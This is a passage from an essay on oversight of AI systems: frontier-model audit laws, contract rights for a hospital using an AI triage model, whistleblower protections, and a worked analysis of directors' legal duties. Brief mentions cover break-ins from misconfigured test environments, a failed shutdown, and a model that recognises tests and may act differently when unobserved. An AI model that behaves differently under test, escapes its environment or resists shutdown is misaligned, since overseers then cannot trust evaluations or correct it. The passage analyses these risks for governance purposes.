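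Illinois has gone further and will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from January 2028, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The auditor needs technical expertise in the safety of advanced models and must explain each way the company departed from the Act. The developer has 30 days to publish a redacted copy and send the report to the state's emergency agency and attorney general. A developer that skips the audit risks a penalty of up to $1 million, or up to $3 million for a repeat violation.

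This audit checks compliance, which is narrower than safety. Each company writes its own framework for managing catastrophic risk, so an auditor could truthfully report that a company had followed its framework even if that framework was weak.

Other states are considering who may conduct audits. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes a California measure that allows only state-registered auditors to conduct AI audits, and a Virginia study of licensing. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that OpenAI has endorsed a federal plan for mandatory outside reviews.

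The most developed proposal comes from Miles Brundage, a former head of policy at OpenAI, and more than 30 other researchers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls for auditors to examine the whole company, including its security, its internal use of AI and how it makes safety decisions. It defines four AI Assurance Levels, and higher levels give more confidence in the findings. According to The Decoder, Level 1 roughly matches today's limited outside testing with restricted access, while Level 4 would give "treaty-grade" assurance. The proposal recommends Level 1 as the minimum for advanced AI and Level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. A director who reads that a model has been "audited" could start by asking which level the audit was, because a Level 1 auditor still has to take much on trust.

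### What accountants have that AI auditors lack

Supporters of AI audits often compare them with financial audits, which have far more detailed standards. An accountant can check a company's debts against rules on which of them count as short-term, but no comparable rules define when an AI model is safe enough. The Transparency Coalition calls a voluntary US government framework from 2023 the only generally recognised one for AI risk. The Illinois Act requires auditors to follow generally accepted standards, but most of those for AI safety have not been written yet. CDT's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) says it remains very hard to build tests that reliably measure what assessors want to know.

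Financial auditors also have a legal right to information. In Britain, a company's auditor can demand its books and explanations from its staff at any time, and a manager who knowingly misleads the auditor can go to prison. METR, by contrast, sees only what a developer agrees to show it. Illinois's law includes access requirements, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), but nobody will know how well they work until the first audits.

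An accountant who carelessly signs off false accounts may face lawsuits, fines or a ban from the profession, while an AI evaluator that wrongly clears a model mainly risks its reputation, because the law on its liability is largely untested. In a US listed company, the board's audit committee must hire and supervise the financial auditor, so managers do not choose who checks their figures.

Financial audits can still fail. The Transparency Coalition cites Arthur Andersen, which collapsed after approving Enron's false accounts, as proof that auditors have a lot to lose. Andersen already had a lot to lose when it approved those accounts, but it also had a strong reason not to upset Enron's managers, because in 2000 Enron paid it about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work. AI companies could copy the later US rules that stop auditors selling many other services to the companies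 they audit.

### When the supplier refuses access

The hospital is in a different position, because the supplier may refuse to show it the model's weights or training data. Most hospitals could do little with either. They have more use for the following rights, which are much easier to obtain before signing a contract than after an accident.

| Contract right | What the hospital could do with it |
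|---|---|
| Written notice of every new version, and the option to keep the old one for 60 days | Repeat its tests before nurses see the new rankings |
| A record for each patient of the time, model version, readings used, ranking and nurse's response | Trace a collapse in the waiting room back to the ranking |
| Permission to test the model and share the results | Warn regulators and other hospitals, which some software licences forbid |
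| Prompt warning of serious errors at other customers | Look for the same error in its own records |
| A rerun of any disputed case on the version that ranked it, with the hospital's expert watching | Learn whether the error repeats, even if nobody can explain it |
| The right to suspend the model without a penalty | Stop using it the same night |

If the supplier built its product on another company's model, the contract should cover changes to that model as well. Otherwise the supplier could truthfully say that its own software had not changed.

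The hospital can also watch for unannounced changes to the model. Each night it could run the same 200 recorded patients through the model and compare the rankings with the previous night's. If a hidden update changed 2% of rankings, the chance of seeing at least one change would be 1 − 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 98%. If it changed only 0.5%, the chance would fall to about 63%. This works only if the model normally gives the same patient the same ranking; otherwise, the hospital must first measure how much the rankings usually vary.

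Several hospitals that use the same product could share the cost of an independent test, with doctors from one hospital judging the rankings at another. A supplier may have a fair commercial reason for refusing to reveal its weights. But if it refuses to reveal which version is running, the hospital can't tell whether any of its evidence is still valid, and I would count that as a reason not to buy.

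### Staff who go around the reporting line

A nurse or engineer may know something that no test or audit has found. California's SB 53 gives safety staff at large developers an anonymous channel for reporting concerns. It also forbids developers to punish safety staff for reporting a serious danger to a manager or the authorities. A dismissed employee must first show that their report contributed to the dismissal. The developer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed them anyway. These protections cover only staff who work on the risk of critical safety incidents, but California's general whistleblower law protects other employees who report breaches of the law.

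Illinois will add its own protections and confidential channels in January 2027, according to MoFo's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The EU's general whistleblower directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. Older laws in Britain and New Zealand protect workers, including nurses, who disclose serious dangers to health or safety.

Legal protection usually helps people only after they have lost their jobs, and some reports will be mistaken or come from someone with a grudge. A board can still make it easier for staff to raise concerns. The two OpenAI employees who objected to unmonitored tests reportedly emailed the executives who were setting the release schedule. Their warning would have been harder to set aside if the reporting channel had also reached a non-executive. The hospital could test such a channel with a planted report, as it would test its incident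 reporting.

### Captured auditors, leaks and a shortage of people

Auditors can become too friendly with the companies they check, and money is only one reason. METR is funded by donations and has a conflict-of-interest policy, but it still needs developers to let it back in. Brundage's new auditing institute has accepted donations from employees of leading AI companies. They may well want more scrutiny, as he says, but an auditor should still disclose such gifts. A state could choose the auditors itself and pay them from a levy on developers. Illinois can already charge large developers for the cost of running its Act, so a levy is plausible. It would end auditors' reliance on developers for fees, but they would also need a legal right of access so that they could criticize a company without being shut out.

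CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed assessment system could protect AI companies more than people. Directors might, for instance, treat a certificate as a substitute for asking questions. Requiring every report to begin with what the auditor could not examine would make that harder.

Developers can reasonably worry that outsiders will leak secrets or lose control of a model. One outside partner built the misconfigured test environments behind all four of Anthropic's break-ins. Anthropic now requires partners to meet set conditions before they run unreleased models without cyber safeguards. METR (2026) limits its most sensitive information to the researchers directly involved, who refer to unreleased models by codename. Investigators can also work on the developer's premises, as METR did at OpenAI. These precautions seem adequate for a small team.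 A company that gave 50,000 contractors access without its weapons filters would struggle to argue that three investigators are too great a risk.

The shortage of qualified people is harder to address. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. Brundage's institute is raising money for a staff of 14, while six of the world's largest technology companies have promised to hire auditors by December 31. Some of those auditors will probably be learning on the job. But much of the work doesn't need rare expertise. An ordinary auditor can compare version numbers, check whether anyone answered last month's alerts, and count the nurses on a night shift.

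## A worked board decision, tested against each legal duty

Suppose the hospital group has so far used the triage model at night only when six nurses were on duty. Managers now propose using it with four, on shifts that receive 4,000 of the year's 20,000 emergencies. They expect to save money and, because the model sorts patients quickly, to shorten the queue. (All the hospital's figures are invented.) The directors have to vote on the proposal, and their legal position will depend partly on what they have read.

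The table compares three versions of the board's file, assuming the board approves the proposal and a patient later dies. The first row is settled law, but every other entry is an inference because no court appears to have ruled on a board's approval of an AI triage model.

| | Due diligence duty (New Zealand) | Duty of care (Australia) | Oversight duty (Delaware) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settled law | The prosecutor must prove that the officer fell short of what a reasonable officer would have done | Directors may rely on managers until something would make a prudent director suspicious | The shareholder must show bad faith, not carelessness |
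| Supplier's letter alone | Serious exposure | Weak defence | Claim probably fails if the board has a working system for hearing about patient safety |
| Full file, no night-shift data | Serious exposure if the board approves without limits | Depends on whether the directors weighed the gap | Claim very probably fails |
| Full file with night-shift evidence and a stopping rule | Good defence while the group follows the rule | Strong defence | Claim fails unless the directors knowingly ignore the rule |

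Directors can owe more than one of these duties at once. For example, directors of an Australian hospital company owe the duty of care under company law and, in most of the country, a due diligence duty much like New Zealand's.

### The supplier's letter alone

In the first version, the file is one page long. The supplier's medical director writes that the model is clinically validated and suitable for use at all hours.

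A prosecutor would start with the group's nurses, because the letter leaves them out. The proposal changes how many there are, and the supplier knows little about them. In Tony Gibson's appeal, Gault quoted official guidance from 2016 on what the safety Act requires of directors and chief executives. They don't have to be safety experts, but they must make a reasonable effort to understand what questions to ask, and must challenge the answers where necessary. A director who approved the change without asking whether anyone had tried the model with four nurses would struggle to meet that standard.

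The directors have a better argument under the Australian duty of care, because managers recommended the proposal and directors can normally trust managers to check a supplier's letter. Star's non-executives won with a similar argument. But they were voting on credit limits, and little in those requests pointed to organised crime, whereas the danger here is obvious from the proposal. The court's summary of the Star ruling, reproduced in Dundas Lawyers' *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Bekier (Liability Judgment)*, describes the test as balancing the potential benefits of a course of action against its reasonably foreseeable risks, and any director can foresee that fewer nurses may catch fewer mistakes.

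Directors owe this duty to the company, so the companies regulator, ASIC, would have to explain how missed emergencies threatened the hospital group, perhaps through lawsuits or the loss of a licence. Mallesons reports that some of the claims over Star failed because ASIC had overstated the threat to the company at the time.

Directors may also know things that are not in the file. According to Clayton Utz, the court treated Star's officers as knowing the contents of some emails that colleagues had forwarded with only "FYI", or at least as having a duty to read them. If the chief executive had forwarded the head of emergency nursing's doubts to a director in that way, the director could not rely on the board paper having left them out.

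In Delaware, the claim would probably fail unless the board had no way of hearing about patient safety. Approving one proposal based on one letter may be careless, even grossly careless, but it isn't bad faith.

### The full file without night-shift data

The second version adds the 3,000-case test, the safety case and the six missed emergencies that staff reported in the first year. A director who reads it carefully will see that the safety case assumes a nurse has three minutes to recheck each ranking, and that nobody has tested this with four nurses on duty.

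The gap matters because the safety case permits 20 missed patients a year, and its own figures already add up to 20. Four of those 20 would arrive on the night shifts in question. If four nurses caught only 20% of the model's 40 errors on those shifts, they would miss 32 patients instead of four, and the yearly total would rise to 48.

This file could help a prosecutor more than the letter would. Gibson had several reasons to doubt the port's information, but these directors would have had a document stating the assumption that the proposal put in doubt. New Zealand's safety Act also makes recklessness a separate offence, punishable by up to five years in prison. A director who recognised the danger and voted for the proposal anyway might face that charge, but the prosecutor would have to prove that the director knowingly took an unreasonable risk.

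Under the Australian duty, much depends on what the directors did about the gap. Suppose they discussed it, learned that patients on short-staffed nights already wait two hours before anyone assesses them, and concluded that the model would do more good than harm. A judgment by Justice Beach, quoted in AICD's *A bit of a fillip for directors*, would help them. He wrote that pursuing an activity with a foreseeable risk of harm does not by itself breach section 180, because people expect directors to take calculated risks. Directors who never noticed the missing data would find it hard to argue that they had taken a calculated risk.

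A Delaware claim would very probably fail, since the directors had received detailed reports and six misses look like a general risk being managed. Writing about the 2026 Boeing decision, Wachtell Lipton (2026) say that Delaware law requires "neither omniscience nor infallibility", only a good-faith effort. Larkin, Bookout and Bannon point out in *Delaware Court of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Board Oversight Claim Against Boeing* that this latitude does not extend to clear legal obligations. If a health regulator had made six nurses a condition of using the model, and the directors knew it, a vote for four would be a decision to break the law.

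### The full file with night-shift evidence

For the third version, the hospital ran an eight-week trial. Four nurses worked with the model. A fifth, who could not see its rankings, independently assessed every patient within 15 minutes so that nobody's safety depended on the untested arrangement. The model ranked seven of 610 emergencies too low. The four nurses caught six of them, and the fifth caught the other.

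Seven errors are too few to measure how well nurses catch them, so internal audit planted 100 wrongly ranked patients in simulated four-nurse shifts. The nurses caught 92. At that rate, the group would miss about 19 patients a year across all shifts. The true catch rate could plausibly be as low as 85%, which would mean 22 missed patients a year, slightly over the limit.

Two emergency doctors from another hospital group reviewed the trial for a fee that did not depend on their answer. They thought it supported the proposal for most of the year, but they could not vouch for the proposal in winter, when respiratory infections fill the waiting room.

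The directors approve the change for six months, ending before winter. A prosecutor would have to identify a further step that a reasonable director would have taken before the vote, and the directors would have a good answer. The planted errors might suggest such a step, because the directors knew that the total could exceed 20. They could have asked for a fifth nurse at the busiest hours, or recorded why they thought a possible excess of two patients was acceptable for six months.

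The duty continues after approval. If managers let the number of nurses fall to three in February and nobody checked, the excellent trial in October would be little help.

### A stopping rule

A stopping rule sets out in advance which results will end a use of the model, who must act and what staff will do instead. None of the three duties explicitly requires one, so its legal value is an inference. It is useful because people who have invested in a project can usually find a reason to continue, and the board makes that harder by setting the threshold early.

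Suppose the hospital goes back to six nurses if it finds three missed emergencies on four-nurse shifts in any quarter. Assume that it finds half of the misses, as the earlier comparison with intensive-care records suggested, and that misses occur independently.

| Missed emergencies a year on these shifts | Expected number found per quarter | Chance that the rule stops the use in a given quarter |
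|---|---|---|
| 4 (the arrangement works as hoped) | 0.5 | 1.4% |
| 32 (the nurses have no time) | 4 | 76% |

If the board lowered the threshold to two, the chance of stopping a dangerous arrangement in the first quarter would rise to 91%, but a good arrangement would also have a 9% chance of being stopped each quarter. The directors have to weigh the risk of missing a dangerous arrangement against the risk of stopping a good one, and they can do so without understanding the model.

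By the time the hospital finds a third missed patient, it has probably missed about six. The rule should therefore include triggers that do not depend on anyone being harmed, such as fewer than four nurses on duty, a new version of the model, or a catch rate below 80% in a monthly test with planted errors.

The nurse in charge should be able to stop use of the AI that night, without a manager's permission, and call in two more nurses. OpenAI's failed shutdown suggests that someone should also test this with a false alarm.

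A cautious lawyer might advise against such a rule because it creates the kind of warning that Delaware shareholders find hard to prove. Three misses in a quarter might otherwise look like a general risk, but the rule makes them a specific warning, defined by the directors, about the same kind of harm that a later patient suffers. This puts directors at risk only if they ignore the rule. If they follow it, it is good evidence that they had a working system, and it could stop the arrangement before it harms more patients.

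### Why a file can defeat a shareholder but not a prosecutor

Every report that the directors read and discussed makes it harder for a Delaware shareholder to prove bad faith, but a New Zealand prosecutor can use the same reports to show what the directors knew when they failed to act.

One risk is that nurses will have no time to recheck rankings. The hospital might record this in its risk register using the form that Debevoise found helpful in Boeing's records, listing too little time as the diagnosis, the chief operating officer as the owner and "monitor" as the response. That entry would make it hard to argue that the directors had abandoned their duty. But a prosecutor could still ask what the monitoring consisted of, and whether a reasonable director would have accepted it while the hospital removed two nurses.

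The prosecutor has a heavier burden of proof than a shareholder suing on the company's behalf, but has an easier case to prove and does not have to show that asking the board to sue would be futile.

The two cases could still overlap. If the company's lawyers advised that using four nurses would breach the safety Act and the directors went ahead, a shareholder could accuse them of knowingly breaking the law. Without such advice, the directors could usually reply that the Act requires what is reasonable and that they honestly thought they were complying. That might defeat the claim of bad faith, but an honest belief alone would not be a defence to the prosecution.

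### The business judgment rule

The business judgment rule gives legal force to courts' reluctance to second-guess honest commercial decisions. Under section 180 of Australia's *Corporations Act 2001*, a director who meets four conditions has met the duty of care for a business decision. The director must decide in good faith and for a proper purpose, have no material personal interest in the matter, learn as much about it as he or she reasonably believes to be appropriate, and rationally believe that the decision is in the company's best interests. A belief counts as rational unless no reasonable person in that position would hold it.

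A chief executive whose bonus depended on cutting nursing costs might fail the condition about personal interest. The letter alone would make it difficult for everyone to meet the condition about information.

Delaware's business judgment rule is more generous to directors than Australia's. Allens' *Advice regarding the business judgment rule* compares the two. A body representing Australian directors commissioned the advice while it was considering reform. Delaware presumes that the rule applies, and a claimant must show at least gross negligence to overcome that presumption. An Australian director must prove that the rule's conditions were met, and Allens reported that none had ever done so.

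That changed in December 2024, when the Federal Court found that four former non-executive directors of Pacific Current, an investment company, had met every condition of the rule. The company had sued them and a fifth former director over a merger, after which it reported a net loss of nearly A$49 million. Mallesons' *The business judgment rule gets another run* lists what the judge considered in deciding whether directors had informed themselves enough: the importance of the decision, the time and cost of finding out more, their confidence in the people investigating, the other demands on the board, and whether the information was reasonably available.

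By those measures, the letter alone looks inadequate. The decision could lead to deaths, an eight-week trial was feasible, and nothing forced the board to vote that day. The second file is closer to adequate for the non-executives, but probably not for the chief executive. Pacific Current's chief executive could not rely on the rule for decisions about one risky part of the business, because he had investigated it inadequately and knew the checks were deficient.

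The business judgment rule protects only decisions, so it did not protect Matthias Bekier of Star over junkets, about which he had not made one. Under the statute, a decision not to act counts. Suppose the hospital's directors hear in March that nurses are overruling the model less often. If they discuss why and resolve to leave the arrangement in place, they have made a judgment that the rule might protect. Noting the report and moving to the next item probably wouldn't count as a judgment. Corrs' *Governance accountability after ASIC v Bekier & Ors* adds that the rule does not cover a board's continuing supervision of risk.

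According to a note to section 180, the rule also does not apply to duties under any other laws, so it gives an Australian director no defence to a workplace safety prosecution. Even if the directors persuaded a judge that they had rationally weighed shorter queues against missed emergencies for the company's benefit, they might still have to show a criminal court that they took reasonable steps to protect the patients.

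### What the minutes should record

Under Australian law, signed minutes are evidence of what happened at a meeting unless someone proves otherwise. Mallesons notes that it is an offence to make false minutes, or to make them materially misleading by leaving something out. The minutes must therefore describe the discussion that took place, even if the directors later wish it had gone differently.

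A useful entry could be short. This one records the vote on the third file.

| What to record | Example |
|---|---|
| The question | A non-executive asked whether anyone had tested the model with four nurses on duty |
| The answer | The chief medical officer said that an eight-week trial had covered 610 emergencies but no winter nights. The directors had received the trial report five days earlier |
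| The dissent | One director voted against. She thought that the four nurses might have taken more care in the trial because they knew a fifth was checking |
| The decision | Approved for six months, with the stopping rule attached. The directors judged that shorter waits justified an estimated three missed emergencies a year on these shifts, and noted that it could be six |
| The follow-up | The chief medical officer will report the results of the monthly tests in March. Two non-executives will visit a four-nurse shift before then |

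The fourth row is the best evidence that the directors weighed the risk. It may make a lawyer nervous, because it shows the directors accepting that the hospital will miss some patients, but leaving it out would remove that evidence without reducing the number of missed patients.

Thin minutes are a problem for a director who has to prove something, such as the conditions of the business judgment rule. Star's non-executives won even though their minutes recorded little questioning, but ASIC had the burden of proof in that case, and the judge drew no adverse inference from the directors' choice not to testify. According to Corrs Chambers Westgarth, the judge would have expected the minutes to record any conscious decision by Star's directors to keep dealing with Suncity, and the basis for it. The firm doesn't think this means that minutes should become transcripts.

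The dissenting director has helped her own position by giving a specific reason, but her vote probably does not end her duty. Once the board approves the proposal, she is still an officer of a hospital that uses the model with four nurses, so she should ask for the test results in March like everyone else.

The board's greatest risk is failing to follow up. If nobody visits the night shift, a prosecutor can use the minutes to prove that the directors thought a visit was necessary. The chair can reduce that risk by putting unfinished actions at the start of the next agenda. The chair is also responsible for making sure that directors have enough information and time for a difficult decision, and should postpone the vote if the trial report arrives on the morning of the meeting.

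### A laboratory's release decision

A laboratory's board may face a similar choice about a model that behaves well in tests but often identifies them as possible tests. A summary that gives only the low rate of misbehaviour is like the supplier's letter. If the file also shows how often the model identifies possible tests, the directors can see that the results may not hold in real use, but not how far they might be wrong. A fuller file would include an experiment measuring how much this changes the model's behaviour, an outside review, and a plan to release the model to a few customers first.

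Approving the release on the basis of the second file would probably not be bad faith under Delaware law. The directors would be taking a known risk after discussing it, and a court would presume in their favour under the business judgment rule. Their position would be worse if they knew that the company was breaking California's SB 53 by skipping a step in its published safety framework. A statute like New Zealand's might not cover the laboratory's distant users.

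A stopping rule can work for a laboratory only if the laboratory can reverse the release. A laboratory that runs the model on its own computers can withdraw it, although harm may already have occurred. If it publishes the weights, it cannot recall the copies, so its directors would need stronger evidence before the release.

### When no evidence supports the safety claim

Suppose the hospital cannot run the night-shift trial. The supplier refuses permission, the records from earlier short-staffed nights are too poor to use, and nobody has studied the model elsewhere with so few nurses. The directors have asked every sensible question and found no evidence that patients would be safe.

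One view is that the directors must then narrow, delay or refuse the use. New Zealand's safety Act requires an organisation to eliminate risks so far as is reasonably practicable and, where it can't, to minimise them. The hospital could eliminate this risk by keeping six nurses. The directors also cannot verify that four nurses can do the rechecking the safety case relies on.

From April 2027, large organisations must give priority to "critical risks". WorkSafe explains that whether a risk is critical depends on how serious the harm would probably be if an incident happened, not on how likely the incident is. Missed emergencies could well qualify, so it would not be enough to reply that they are rare.

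The opposing view is that the law requires reasonable steps, not certainty. Gault accepted that reasonable does not mean perfect, and quoted an Australian ruling that an officer does not have to take every reasonably practicable measure required of the organisation. Hospitals could never adopt anything new if directors had to wait for proof. Refusal can also harm people: if patients on short-staffed nights wait two hours for an assessment, a model that ranks them within a minute might prevent more deaths than it causes.

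The second view states the legal standard correctly, but that doesn't mean the directors may approve the proposal. They have taken reasonable steps to find evidence, but they still have to take reasonable steps to protect patients. When nothing supports the safety claim, a reasonable director would usually choose an option that does not depend on it. No court appears to have decided this point for AI, so this too is an inference.

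The answer also depends on what would happen without the model. If influenza has kept two nurses at home, the choice is between four nurses with the model and four without it, and fairly modest evidence that the model helps could justify using it. But if managers plan to remove the two nurses to save money, the board should compare four nurses with the model to six without it, because it cannot use a shortage it is about to approve to justify the model.

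The health sector could eventually agree on what evidence is enough. Under the amended New Zealand Act, industry groups and unions can draft codes of practice. Simpson Grierson explain that following an approved code for a particular risk will count as meeting the duty for that risk. Without such a code for AI triage, each board has to defend its own judgement about the evidence.

A laboratory may be unable to find out how its model behaves when the model is confident that nobody is watching. Its directors could argue that a competitor will release a similar model anyway, but common practice did not settle the question in Gibson's case and probably would not here. They could release the model only to answer questions, with no access to email, payments or other companies' systems. This would reduce what the model could do unobserved, although it could still do harm through its answers.

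The hospital also has a narrower option. A nurse could rank every patient first, and the software could let the model move patients up the queue but never down. The board would no longer need to claim that the model rarely misses emergencies, because any patient it missed would keep the place the nurse had given him. However, more patients would count as urgent, which could delay the sickest, and nurses might take less care if they expected the model to correct them. This option would also save less money, since four nurses might not have time to rank everyone. Still, a nurse who heard the man with asthma speaking in short phrases could mark him as urgent, and the model could not lower his priority.
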